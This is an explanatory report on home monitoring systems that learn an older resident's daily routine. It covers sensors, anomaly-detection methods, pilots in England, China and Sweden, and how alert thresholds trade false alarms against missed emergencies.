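# Safety of AI systems that learn a baseline of normal life for vulnerable people

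## What these systems do and who uses them

Some home care systems learn what an ordinary day looks like for the person they monitor, the resident, and send a message when a day differs from it. They are a form of telecare, the remote support of older and disabled people at home. Sensors record daily activity, such as movement in a room or the opening of a door. Software uses these records to build and store a description of the resident's usual behaviour, called the baseline, and compares each new day with it. A responder is anyone who has to act on a message, whether a relative, a care worker, a nurse, a call centre or an ambulance crew.

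*Anomaly Detection Technologies for Dementia Care* (Lai, Ye and Mihailidis, 2025), a review of 78 studies, found that the main motives for installing such systems were early diagnosis, safety, and relief for carers combined with more independence for the person with dementia. Many of those studies tested software only on simulated or existing data, never in an occupied home, so the research literature is a weak guide to how the systems behave in daily use.

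### One day in one home

A hypothetical service monitors 1,000 homes, each with six sensors and one older resident who lives alone. One home has motion sensors in the bedroom, bathroom, kitchen and living room, a contact switch on the front door, and a smart plug that measures the current drawn by the kettle. Each sensor sends a short radio signal to a hub, which passes it over the internet to the provider's servers.

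At 7.05 the bedroom sensor fires, at 7.08 the bathroom sensor fires, and at 7.25 the kettle draws power for three minutes. Software combines these signals to infer events: the resident got up, used the bathroom and made a hot drink. The kettle's plug cannot show whether the resident or a visiting neighbour made the drink, which is why many services prefer people who live alone. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) evaluates home sensors in three English councils, given the pseudonyms Riverbourne, Eastvale and Steelgate. Riverbourne put most of its sensors into one-person homes because its software could not tell two people apart.

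Over the first weeks, the software learns when events in the resident's day usually happen and how much their timing varies. Suppose she gets up between 6.40 and 7.50 on most days, but one morning the bedroom is still quiet at 8.30. This is a deviation, a measured difference from the baseline, and it may or may not mean that something is wrong. She may be ill, have fallen or be at her sister's, or the bedroom sensor's battery may be flat. Six simple sensors cannot distinguish between these cases, so the system sends an alert and leaves a person to find out the cause.

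*Senior Lifestyle IoT app enables longer independent home life* (Links, 2015) gives an example of such a message, "normally Ann is out of bed by now", followed by a suggestion to call her. The matter probably ends there if Ann answers, but otherwise somebody with a key has to go round. Some systems can also act physically, for instance by cutting the power to a cooker, which raises separate safety questions.

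### Pendants, fixed rules and learned baselines

The pendant alarm is the older and more familiar device. The resident wears a button on a cord or wristband and presses it when in trouble, and an operator then speaks through a base unit in the home. The alarm works only if the resident presses the button. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. In 143 falls the person was alone and could not get up without help, and 40 of these falls led to an hour or more on the floor. Call alarms were widely available, but in most of the falls that led to this long wait, the person did not use one. Severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long wait about eightfold, though the sample was small and the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 31.

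The button is even harder to rely on when the user has dementia. In Norway, Puaschitz, Jacobsen and colleagues (2023), in *Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms*, drew on 19 interviews with people with dementia. They reported that 54% did not know they had an alarm and 46% were not wearing it, though each percentage represents only a handful of people. In a later round of interviews, one couple kept their alarm hanging on the living-room wall.

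Sensor systems don't require anyone to press a button, and they can apply one rule to everybody instead of learning each person's routine. In Luyang District in Hefei, China, a government-funded programme launched in 2025 has put door sensors and smoke detectors into the homes of over 600 older people living alone, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). A community worker receives a warning when a door has not moved for more than 24 hours. According to a Chinese television report, *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (冀, 2026), 48 hours without door use triggers a more serious warning, and Hefei as a whole now monitors more than 13,100 older people.

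A fixed rule works from the first evening, and anyone can check whether the software applied it correctly, but it ignores differences between people. If a resident who goes out every morning comes home at noon on Monday and collapses in the hall, the 24-hour rule produces no alert until noon on Tuesday. The same rule repeatedly produces false alerts for a housebound neighbour whose only visitor comes every other day. A learned baseline could flag the first resident on Monday evening, when the usual movement in the kitchen fails to appear, and avoid the false alerts for the second. However, the baseline offers no protection during its learning period, and the reason for each alert is harder to inspect.

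Systems that learn a personal baseline can still produce some of the same false alarms as those that use a fixed rule. In Shanghai's Putuo District, a service checks on residents when their water meter shows less than 0.01 cubic metres (10 litres) in a day. According to 冀's report, it produced 953 warnings in a month, mainly because residents were travelling, staying with their children or in hospital. An empty home also departs from almost anyone's baseline, so a learning system would give much the same warning unless someone told it that the resident was away.

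Many products mix the two methods. The platforms that Wherton and colleagues studied offered machine learning, adjustable limits or both, along with notifications for predefined events. A buyer told that a system "learns" should therefore ask which alerts depend on learning.

### Emergencies, unusual days and slow decline

The same sensors can serve three different jobs, and a system that does one well may be useless for another.

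An emergency, such as a fall, calls for help within minutes. The baseline matters least here, because a person lying on the bathroom floor needs help whatever her habits are. Getting help to her depends on a sensor that recognises the event itself and a responder who is awake and nearby. One community in Nanjing's Gulou District has fitted radar units, which track movement without taking pictures, in the homes of 87 older residents living alone. When one of them fell in the bathroom and could not get up, a social worker saw the warning on her phone and, as she told 冀, colleagues reached the home within a few minutes. The six sensors of the example service would do much worse. If the resident fell beside her bed at eleven at night, the lack of movement would look like sleep, and the first clear deviation would come the next morning.

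A personal baseline is most obviously suited to spotting unusual days. A missed meal, a night of pacing or a late start is meaningful only when compared with what that resident usually does. The response can take an hour or two, and a phone call is often enough. Unusual days are hard to interpret, though, because healthy people have them too.

Slow decline happens over months, so the software must keep old data for comparison. Links gave the example of a resident who walks through the house noticeably more slowly than two months earlier, a change that relatives who visit every week can easily miss. The useful response is a medical appointment or a review of the care package. Nobody needs to be on call at night, but somebody has to look at the trend and take it to a doctor. In the English councils, that person was usually a relative.

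*A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* (Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues, 2025) describes a research platform, tested in Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands, that made similar distinctions. It treated falls and getting lost as emergencies, sent a separate kind of notification for departures from routine, and used long-run data to predict future risk. Research on sensing routines in the wider population divides in much the same way. Of the 203 studies reviewed in *Routine Computing* (Pavlov, Li and colleagues, 2026), 54 dealt with actions lasting seconds or minutes, 69 with patterns over days or weeks, and 80 with patterns over months or years.

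Steelgate's two pilot systems reported changes in activity but sent no urgent alerts, because they could not connect to the council's existing emergency service. Families therefore could not rely on the sensors as a fall alarm. The council offered participants a separate emergency kit free of charge, which they could refuse.

### Present use

The commercial system Sensara learns a baseline using eight wireless sensors. According to Amabili and colleagues, it sets this baseline after two weeks of use. Links, whose company promoted the product, gave the same period ten years earlier. Both sources describe how the product works without measuring how good a two-week baseline is.

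In November 2026, ministers announced a pilot at Razak Mansion, a Kuala Lumpur housing block where more than 60% of residents are older adults. AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026) reports that up to 50 homes will have radar and thermal sensors, but no cameras, for six months. A fall or "unusual inactivity" will send an alert to caregivers and security staff. The organisers want to know whether the technology is safe, effective and affordable enough to run more widely. The project was still being designed, with procurement to follow, and officials expected it to start in early 2027, so it has produced no results. In AsiaOne's account, neither minister explained whether "unusual" will mean unusual for that resident or longer than a limit set for everyone.

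| Service | Scale | What triggers an alert | Personal baseline? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luyang District, Hefei | Over 600 homes | No door use for 24 hours; smoke | No, fixed rule | Xinhua |
| Putuo District, Shanghai | 953 warnings in a month | Under 10 litres of water in a day | No, fixed rule | 冀 |
| Razak Mansion, Kuala Lumpur | Up to 50 homes, from early 2027 | Fall or unusual inactivity | Not announced | AsiaOne |
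| Sensara | Commercial product | Departure from the resident's routine | Yes, after two weeks | Amabili and colleagues |
| Eastvale and Riverbourne, England | Over 600 and about 100 in use | Changes in routine; predefined events | Mixed | Wherton and colleagues |

Families also buy monitoring privately. The writer Steven Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi, a device that listens to the home and picks up coughs, toilet flushes and scraps of conversation. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises Blum's essay and its central worry, which is whether a man of that age can truly understand what he is agreeing to.

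### Why the resident's vulnerability matters

Unlike the owners of ordinary household gadgets, many residents cannot complain when a system fails. In Eastvale, 77% of the people with home sensors were 75 or older and 36% had dementia. Wherton and colleagues interviewed only 3 residents, compared with 16 relatives and other informal carers, mainly because residents lacked the capacity to consent.

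Faults are the first problem. Some residents unplugged the hub, and sensors fell off walls. Other residents had forgotten the sensors or never noticed them. In Riverbourne, staff could not check battery levels remotely, so they had to visit every home every six months. A dead sensor can cause a silent failure, where alerts stop without anyone knowing, and a resident with dementia is unlikely to report it. The dashboard built by Amabili and colleagues shows "offline" in its own colour so that carers do not mistake a disconnected device for a quiet day.

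Phone calls are another weak point. Calling is the easiest way to check an alert, but an unanswered call doesn't show whether the person is safe. On 15 June 2026, community workers in Hefei learned that a resident living alone had not used the door for 48 hours. They rang several times, got no answer and went to the home at once. Relatives then told them that the resident was in hospital with a lung complaint. Someone with advanced dementia may also answer and say that all is well when it is not.

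Sensor data can conflict with what carers and families report. In Riverbourne, a paid carer asked for more hours because a resident regularly stayed up until 2am, but the sensors showed that person in bed at 11pm. The sensors may well have been right. In another Riverbourne case, a family felt that social care staff "prioritized the data over other things" and played down the danger of their grandmother's wandering. A resident who could describe her own night might settle such a dispute, but the residents who gain most from a system that needs no button are often the least able to correct it. Without a resident's account, the data can only be weighed against what other people say, and the outcome can change how much care she gets.

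### Counting right and wrong alerts

Three measures describe how well a system distinguishes days when a resident needs help from days when they do not. One is sensitivity, the share of real events that the system flags. If 5 of the 1,000 residents in the example service need help on one day and the system sends an alert for 4 of them, its sensitivity is 80%.

The other 995 residents have ordinary days, but the system sends false alerts for 20 of them. Its specificity, the share of ordinary days on which it sends no alert, is 975 out of 995, or 98%. Responders receive 24 alerts, of which 4 concern someone who needs help. The predictive value, the share of alerts that concern a real event, is therefore 4 out of 24, or about 17%. A provider could truthfully advertise the 98% figure even though five out of six alerts are false.

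Sensitivity is the hardest of the three to establish in practice. The service can follow up each of the day's 24 alerts, but it will learn about the fifth resident, whom the system missed, only if someone finds her by other means. The Nanjing community reported that its 87 radar units had led to the rescue of 3 residents who fell, but calculating sensitivity would also require the number of falls the radar missed.

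## Learning what is normal for one person

Building a baseline means deciding which behaviours to measure, how many days to learn from, and how to compare a new day with the old ones. Each decision changes which days the software flags, even if the resident's behaviour stays the same.

### Which behaviours to measure

One way to choose what to measure is to ask the people concerned. For *Detecting Anomalies in Daily Activity Routines of Older Persons* (2022), Shahid, Saguna and Åhlund interviewed residents and relatives in Skellefteå, Sweden, and most of them wanted to know about meals. The researchers therefore measured how many minutes each resident spent in the kitchen at her usual mealtimes. Time in the kitchen doesn't prove that anyone ate, but a relative can understand the measure without training.

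Another approach starts with the illness to be detected. In *An Unsupervised Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Approach for Adverse Health Conditions*, Bijlani, Nilforooshan and Kouchaki (2022) focused on bathroom use and disturbed nights to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia. They left out time spent in kitchens, lounges and hallways because the sensors could not distinguish the resident from a carer there. Bathroom movement between midnight and 6am contributed most to their anomaly scores, with a median share of about 30%.

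Some conditions have no obvious sensor measurement. Delirium, for example, is a sudden, fluctuating disturbance of attention and awareness that clinicians normally diagnose face to face. In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found sensor substitutes for only three items on a ten-item clinical checklist (agitation, disturbed sleep and disorientation) and none for inattention. They added a score for vital signs and a rule for suspected urinary infection that required both an abnormal temperature and more than ten bathroom visits in a day.

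For disorientation they used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable someone's movement between rooms is. The software counts the day's moves from each room to every other room and turns the counts into probabilities. The entropy rate is

H = −Σ πᵢ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where πᵢ is the long-run share of moves that start in room i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next room is j, and the sum runs over all pairs of rooms. If the resident always goes from the bedroom to the bathroom, the bedroom adds nothing to H. If she goes to the bathroom half the time and the kitchen the other half, it adds as much as two destinations can.

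The entropy formula does not account for time of day, so a person's usual round of the house produces the same value at three in the morning as at three in the afternoon. Mou and colleagues found that median entropy was about 0.2 higher in people with dementia than in healthy people from another dataset. The two groups lived in different homes, and a difference between groups does not establish that one person's entropy rises on the day they become confused.

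### How many days to learn from

Published learning periods run from about a week to a year. Mou and colleagues compared each day with the previous 10. Grgurić, Mošmondor and Huljenić (2019, *The SmartHabits*) tested the SmartHabits system in Zagreb. It needed at least 7 days of data and then used the most recent 30. Shahid and colleagues had between about 80 days and a year of history for each mealtime.

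A short learning period gives the resident a working baseline sooner, but ten days include each weekday only once or twice. A weekly bath or a Sunday lunch with family can then look unusual because the software has hardly any examples of it. A long period captures the weekly pattern but leaves the resident without personal alerts for months. The project that supplied Mou and colleagues' data monitored its participants for 50 days on average, so for many of them monitoring would have ended before an 80-day learning period was over.

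Bijlani and colleagues used two different periods of past data, which suppliers may treat as one. Their software scored new behaviour against the resident's whole earlier record, then judged whether that score was high by comparing it only with recent scores. Their best models used scores from the last 7 to 14 days. A buyer should ask how long both periods are and which fixed rules apply to the resident until the baseline is ready.

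### Averages and normal ranges

The simplest method stores the mean for each activity and the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Shahid and colleagues set limits two standard deviations either side of the mean. One resident averaged 87 minutes in the kitchen between 6am and 9am, with a standard deviation of 29 minutes, so her limits were 29 and 145 minutes. If her time there fell outside those limits, or she never came in, the system texted a relative.

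About 95% of values fall within two standard deviations of the mean if they follow a bell curve, but 12 of the 13 mealtime routines did not follow one. The researchers instead used Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean, whatever the distribution. With k = 2, this guarantees only that no more than a quarter of meals will fall outside the limits.

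The system flagged 48 of 716 meals, or 7%, during July and August 2020. One household had 13 flagged breakfasts out of 69, while another had none out of 56. When the system reported an empty kitchen between 16:00 and 17:59, one relative replied "Late dinner!" Another relative was told there had been no activity before 08:00, but had been in touch with the resident at 08:03, when she was in the kitchen. Both alerts resulted from the fixed cutoffs of the mealtime window. The researchers could learn the cause of an alert only if a relative wrote back, so they could not calculate a predictive value.

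SmartHabits also learned ranges, but it presented them to carers as readable rules. One rule sent a message if the living-room sensor detected no motion between 19:11 and 23:56. The software found about 23 patterns per home in the first 30 days. Carers accepted 61% of the rules it proposed, so evidently not every regular habit is worth an alert. No resident had an emergency during the six-month pilot, so the pilot could not test whether the accepted rules would detect one.

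### Isolation forests and autoencoders

Checking each measure against its own range can miss a day when sleep, movement and temperature are all slightly odd. An isolation forest combines the measures. For example, the software might have five measures for each of ten days. It picks one measure at random, such as the sleep score, and splits the days into two groups at a random value. It repeats this within each group until every day is on its own. A day unlike the rest is usually separated in fewer cuts than an ordinary day. Each full set of cuts is called a tree. Because the cuts are random, the software builds many trees (Mou and colleagues used 20) and averages the number of cuts each day needed.

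This only ranks days from most to least unusual. A setting called contamination determines how unusual a day must be to count as anomalous. At 10%, the software labels about one in ten of the baseline days anomalous, whether or not anything was wrong with the resident.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. After training on one person's usual days, it should rebuild similar days accurately and unfamiliar days badly. The size of the difference between the original and the rebuilt version is called the reconstruction error. Mou and colleagues used an autoencoder designed for sequences and scored each day by how far its reconstruction error exceeded the error on the previous ten days.

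They ran both methods on records from people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, collected between April and June 2019. Only 13 of the 56 participants had enough data for even one valid comparison. The project had introduced its mattress sensors late and some people refused them, so only some of the group had sleep data.

The 13 people contributed 492 test days. The isolation forest flagged 77 of them (15.65%) and the autoencoder flagged 78 (15.85%). The totals are similar because the researchers set the autoencoder's cut-off at 15% to match the isolation forest. The two methods often flagged different days. For each person, the days flagged by both methods made up between 0% and 40% of the days flagged by either, although two of the three people with no overlap had only one or two test days.

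In total, 29 days were flagged by both methods and 97 by only one of them. If the methods had flagged days independently at the same rates, they would have shared about 12, so they were responding to something in common. Still, whether a family received an alert on a particular day would have depended heavily on which method the supplier had picked.

The dataset contained no confirmed cases of delirium, so nobody can calculate sensitivity or specificity from it. Mou and colleagues point out that the flagged days tended to come in clusters, as delirium does, and that several measures often worsened together. This is weak evidence that the flagged days reflected delirium, because a visiting relative or a faulty sensor can also disturb several days in a row, and an isolation forest tends to select days on which several measures are extreme. The study shows that the calculation is feasible in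 homes with enough data, but it does not show that the calculation detects delirium.

It also shows that whether a day counts as "anomalous" depends partly on a setting. In a home where nothing changes, the latest of eleven days will still be the oddest about once in eleven times, or 9%. A contamination setting of 10% puts the cut-off inside the range of the previous ten days, so the software would flag at least about 9% of days even in a completely stable home. In the example service, flagging 15.7% of days would mean 157 alerts a day from 1,000 homes. A lower setting would reduce the number without any change in the residents, and the provider has to choose it with the responders' capacity in mind.

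### Distance from earlier days

The matrix profile is a method for finding unusual periods in a resident's own record. The software cuts the record into short stretches, three days long in Bijlani and colleagues' study, and calculates how much each stretch differs from every other. It keeps only the difference from the closest match, and a stretch is unusual if that difference is large.

Bijlani and colleagues used a variant that groups the stretches into blocks, which makes it less sensitive to noise. It scores each new block by its average distance from earlier blocks and flags those that score high compared with recent ones. They tested it on 9,363 days of movement data from 15 people with dementia, each of whom had had at least one confirmed urinary infection. The records contained 31 infections and 10 hospital admissions.

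The best version had an average sensitivity of 84.3%. It flagged 5.1% of days, or about 32 alerts per person over 624 days. Its predictive value was 7.2%, meaning that about one alert in fourteen matched a labelled event. Some of the other alerts may have concerned real problems, because the researchers had labels only for infections and admissions.

The 84% sensitivity figure makes the method look better than it is. Because the start of an infection is hard to date, an alert counted as correct if it came anywhere from 10 days before the recorded date to 7 days after it. If 32 alerts were scattered at random over 624 days, at least one would fall within such an 18-day period about 60% of the time, so the method beat chance by about 24 percentage points. The researchers also reported the best of many combinations of settings tried on the same 15 people, so the advantage would probably be smaller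 in a new group.

Adding up the separate scores for each behaviour gave a sensitivity of 84.7% with 33 alerts per person, and a more elaborate model brought little further benefit. Buyers may therefore be better off with a sum of a few well-chosen measures, which they can inspect, than with a complex model that gives similar results.

### Routines the resident has described

Software can also check behaviour against what the resident says she does. For *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025), Contreras, Smola and colleagues in Edinburgh interviewed older people about their routines and wrote selected routines as logical formulas. One formula describes the resident moving from the bedroom to the corridor and then the bathroom, and closing the shower door. A program called a model checker tests whether the recorded sensor events satisfy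 the formula. If they do not, it returns the sequence of events that broke it, so a person can see why the check failed.

The published results cover two people in their late sixties, each over one week. Of 21 daily checks, 3 failed. One resident stepped back into the corridor before her shower, which broke the expected order, although she probably still washed. On a Sunday, she did not open the fridge by 9.30 to get salad for her pets. The other resident normally went to the medication dispenser between 7am and 9am, but one Friday did not enter the lounge, which is on the way there, until after 9.50. Only the late medicine suggested a possible health risk.

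This approach does not need weeks of sensor history to define what is normal. However, researchers had to write each formula by hand, and a resident with dementia may not be able to describe her routine reliably. Relatives can help if they know what she does when they are away.

The same technique can test the sensors. Contreras and colleagues wrote a formula requiring motion in the kitchen before any other kitchen event. The records sometimes violated it when the resident opened the bin, probably because the motion sensor did not cover that corner. A baseline built from those records would have understated her use of the kitchen.

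### Video models without a personal baseline

Video-language models, which answer written questions about a clip, need no learning period in the home because they apply general knowledge of what a fall looks like. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) tested a prototype from the authors' own company that sends short thermal-camera clips to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one occupied bedroom, the model made no false detections during 76 hours of ordinary life, but recognised only 4 of 9 staged falls in view of the camera.

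The model's instructions included a sentence saying that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Without that sentence, the model recognised all 9 falls and still made no false calls in ordinary life, but it also classed people who deliberately lay down on the floor as having fallen. The sentence had much the same effect as the contamination setting in an isolation forest. The researchers staged the falls themselves in a single room, so the test gives little evidence of how frail people fall in other homes.

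Larger tests of home video are less relevant to care. *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on multiple-choice questions about home-camera clips, and the best model answered 81.2% correctly. Only 8% of the questions were about indoor scenes, and more than half involved animals. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier collection of 1,203 videos, which included falls by older people. Its human annotators needed a separate label, "vague abnormal", for clips they could not agree on. None of these tests measured whether a model could identify what was usual for a particular resident.

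### What spoils a baseline

Illness during the learning period can stop the system from detecting the same illness later. Suppose a resident normally visits the bathroom twice a night, but an infection raises this to eight visits for one week of a two-week learning period. Her mean becomes five and her standard deviation three, so an upper limit set two standard deviations above the mean is eleven. Another infection that causes eight visits a night will not trigger an alert. If she is ill for the whole two weeks, the faulty baseline is easier to spot, because alerts begin when she recovers.

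The basic matrix profile has a similar weakness. It uses only the closest match, so one earlier infection can make the next look normal. Averaging over all earlier blocks, as Bijlani and colleagues did, reduces this effect. Whatever the method, the provider should show the finished baseline to the resident or someone who knows her and ask whether the weeks it covers were typical.

**Other people and pets.** In one Skellefteå flat, bathroom visits usually lasted under 10 minutes, but on 5, 12, 19 and 26 August they lasted 20 to 25 because, according to the care records, a home-care worker came each week to help with bathing. A peak on the same weekday each week is a useful sign that the software has counted somebody else's visit as a change in the resident.

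Mou and colleagues argue that a carer's regular movements become part of the baseline and so do not cause alerts by themselves, but this is true only until the carer changes her hours or goes on holiday. Regular visits can also hide a problem with the resident. If a carer makes breakfast at eight, activity in the kitchen looks normal even when the resident has stayed in bed. Two people moving separately also raise entropy, because the software treats their movements as one person's erratic path. The dataset did not record who lived with whom, so the researchers could not check how much this affected their results.

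The people in Bijlani and colleagues' wider cohort lived with their carers, so their baselines partly reflect the carers' activity. One carer interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* (Spann, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) liked her sensor system overall but found the data hard to interpret when more than one person was at home. Signs of a second person or a pet include almost simultaneous movement in rooms far apart, or activity while the resident is known to be out. A provider can mark known visits in the record, as long as someone keeps the visit times up to date.

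Mou and colleagues compared each test day with ten baseline days, and discarded the comparison if the test day had missing data or at least five of the baseline days were missing. This removed about a fifth of possible test days for the typical participant. A live service would be unable to judge whether those days were normal, and would have to tell responders so.

When fewer baseline days were missing, the researchers filled the gaps with the person's median value. This allows the calculation to run, but it makes the person's life look more regular than it is, so normal variation may look unusual. Gaps can also follow the events that matter most, such as a hospital stay. If readings from one room fall to zero while the others continue as usual, the likely cause is a dead sensor, whereas zero readings throughout the home suggest that the person is away or the hub is disconnected.

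Some residents have no stable routine to learn, so their normal range can cover almost anything they might do. Suppose a woman spends an average of 40 minutes in the kitchen each morning, with a standard deviation of 25. If the lower limit is two standard deviations below the average, it is minus 10 minutes, and no visit can be short enough to cause an alert. Only a separate rule for complete absence will catch a missed breakfast.

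An isolation forest ranks days against each other, so for someone with a very regular routine, it may flag a trivial change because every other day was nearly identical. Before relying on a baseline, the provider should check whether each resident's normal range is narrow enough that a day when she needs help could fall outside it. If it isn't, a fixed rule or regular phone calls would protect her better.

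## Setting the alert threshold

A baseline lets the software score each day by how unusual it was. The provider then has to set the alert threshold, the score at which the system sends an alert. A lower threshold catches more real events but produces more false alerts.

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed emergencies, because a harmless day and a dangerous one can produce the same sensor record. Porteus and Brownsell (2000), in *Exploring Technologies for Independent Living for Older People*, gave the example of someone who gets up at 3am, makes tea and sits in the lounge for hours. He may be unable to sleep, or he may be too dizzy to call the doctor.

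### Why most alerts are false

Suppose each resident in the example service has one real event every 100 days on average. The software catches 80% of these events and flags 5% of ordinary days, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%. On an average day, 10 of the 1,000 residents have an event, and the software sends alerts for 8 of them. It also sends alerts for 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 people. Responders receive about 58 alerts, of which 8 are real, so the predictive value is about 14%.

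The general formula is

predictive value = (s × f) / (s × f + (1 − c) × (1 − f))

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and f is the share of days with a real event. The term s × f is the share of days with a correct alert, and (1 − c) × (1 − f) is the share with a false one. When f is small, ordinary days outnumber the others so heavily that a small percentage of them swamps the real events.

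| Real events per resident | Real events a day in 1,000 homes | Correct alerts | False alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 days | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| One in 100 days | 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| One in 1,000 days | 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

The software is identical in all three rows. A supplier can measure sensitivity and specificity in a trial, but f depends on the buyer's residents and on what the buyer counts as an event. If a product works well for people just out of hospital, almost all of its alerts may still be false among healthier people.

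Better sensitivity raises the predictive value only slightly. If an event occurs on one day in 100, catching every event would raise the predictive value from 14% to 17%, while flagging 1% of ordinary days instead of 5% would raise it from 14% to 45%. A buyer comparing two products with similar sensitivity should therefore look first at what share of ordinary days each one flags.

### Checking many measures at once

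The 5% in this example applies to the whole system, but suppliers may quote a rate for each measure. Suppose the software checks ten measures, such as time in bed, bathroom visits and use of the kettle, and flags each on 5% of ordinary days. If the measures are independent, the chance that none is flagged on an ordinary day is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. The system would then raise at least one flag on about 40% of ordinary days, and would flag roughly 400 homes a day in the example service.

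Even low false alarm rates add up across detectors and homes. Tanaka, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Detection System for Six Kinds of Abnormal Behavior of the Elderly*, built separate detectors for two kinds of fall, wandering, appliances left on, being housebound and being semi-bedridden. They tested the detectors on nine years of simulated data for one older person living alone. At the settings they preferred, no detector produced more than one false alarm every 50 days. Together, the six produced about 0.05 a day, which would be about 50 a day across 1,000 homes. The rate would probably be higher in real homes, since the simulation left out sensor faults and seasonal changes in habits.

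Real measures are rarely independent. *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* (Van Kasteren, Bradford and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian woman whose bathroom sensor fired an average of 37 times on hot days and 20 on cold ones. Her bedroom sensor also fired more often in the heat. When flags tend to fall on the same days, the share of days with at least one flag would be below 40%. But several flags on one day are then weaker evidence of trouble than they look, because a single harmless cause may explain them all.

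### A pilot with 61 alerts

Porteus and Brownsell reported on a British trial run by Anchor Trust, a housing and care provider, and the telecoms company BT. The system had motion sensors in each room, switches on the fridge and entry doors, and a thermometer in the main living area. It compared new data with each resident's usual pattern and checked for five conditions: staying in bed late, low activity, altered use of the fridge, a cold room and a change in movement around the home. Residents' habits varied more than the designers had expected, and a late television programme was enough to change someone's evening routine.

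Over more than 5,000 days of data from 22 residents, the system raised about 60 alerts, or 1.2 per 100 days. This was far fewer than in the example service, but none of the alerts concerned an emergency. Two residents did fall, but both used their ordinary community alarms at once, before the system could detect the falls. With only two known falls, even a detector that caught 80% of them would have added only one or two real alerts to the 60. Porteus and Brownsell argued that the system would have found both people if they had been unable to call, but the trial did not test this.

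Van Kasteren and colleagues give a different count for the same pilot, taken from its independent evaluator, Andrew Sixsmith. He counted 61 alerts, of which 46 were false. This suggests a predictive value of 25%, whereas the report by Porteus and Brownsell implies zero. The most likely explanation is that the evaluator accepted some alerts as correct because the resident's behaviour had been unusual, although nobody needed help. Under the stricter definition, which counts any alert as false if nobody needed help that day, all of them were false. Readers of a supplier's figures therefore need to know which definition the supplier used.

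### Weighing false alerts against missed events

A threshold can be right even when its alerts have a low predictive value. If checking an alert takes a two-minute phone call and missing an event can leave someone on the floor overnight, many needless calls may be worth making. Elkan (2001) set out the general rule for such decisions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

Let p be the probability that the resident needs help, c_F the cost of a false alert and c_M the cost of a missed event. Sending an alert risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_F, and staying silent risks p × c_M. The alert is the better choice when the second loss is larger, which happens when

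p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If missing an event is 20 times as bad as making a needless call, the system should send an alert whenever the probability of an event exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. This ratio need not be based on money. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* infers it from people's choices. For example, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A provider can similarly ask residents and families how many needless calls they would accept to catch one real event.

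Both costs must be measured from the same reference point. A correct alert still requires somebody to call or visit, so c_M is how much worse silence is than an alert on a day when the resident needs help. If the responder would arrive too late to change the outcome, c_M is small even when the event is serious.

The same method can score a whole system. The score is the number of correct alerts minus the number of false ones multiplied by c_F/c_M. With a ratio of 1 to 20 and one event per 100 days, the example service scores 8 − 50/20, or 5.5 a day. With the same software and the same ratio but one event per 1,000 days, it scores 0.8 − 50/20, or −1.7 a day, so it would do better to send no alerts.

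A system's alerts can be accurate enough on average even when some are not worth sending. If 14% of its alerts are right overall, it may send some at a probability of 40% and others at 2%. If a false alert does one-twentieth as much harm as a missed problem, the 2% alerts fail the test, even though the average passes easily. The provider therefore has to check whether the alerts just above the threshold are worth sending.

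The rule also requires a probability, but an isolation forest or an autoencoder only scores how unusual a day is. A provider can estimate the probability only by recording what responders found after alerts at different scores.

#### Why the cost of a false alert changes

Elkan pointed out that the same kind of error can be worse in one case than in another, as when a bank loses more by approving a large fraudulent payment than a small one. In home care, the harm from a false alert depends largely on who has to act and when. The Anchor and BT system first rang the resident, who could press 1 to confirm that all was well, and it contacted a carer only if she asked for help or did not answer. About three quarters of the residents and carers thought its sensitivity "just right", perhaps because most false alerts gave them so little trouble. However, one resident described a neighbour with so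 many false calls that the warden "had to travel in at odd hours of the night". If a false alert that leads to a night visit is five times as bad as one that leads to a phone call, the threshold in the earlier example rises from about 5% to 5/25, or 20%.

Each false alert also does more harm as the number of alerts rises. The first of the day takes up a few spare minutes, but the fiftieth may delay help for someone who needs it, and a long run of them can make responders slower to act. So c_F, the harm from a false alert, depends partly on the threshold, but it is a constant in the formula. A provider has to choose a provisional threshold, count the alerts it produces, revise c_F and recalculate the threshold.

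The harm from a missed event also varies. Both people who fell in the British pilot could press a button for help, so the sensors' failure to raise an alert did them little harm. A missed alert could be far more dangerous for a resident with advanced dementia who lives alone, which justifies a lower threshold for her.

### A model for urinary infections

Most home systems have no record of confirmed events to test a threshold against. *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, a model developed with 117 people in England, nearly all of them living with dementia. Motion sensors recorded movement in the home, and a mat recorded sleep, heart rate and breathing at night. The full dataset covered 27,828 person-days, each being one day of monitoring for one person.

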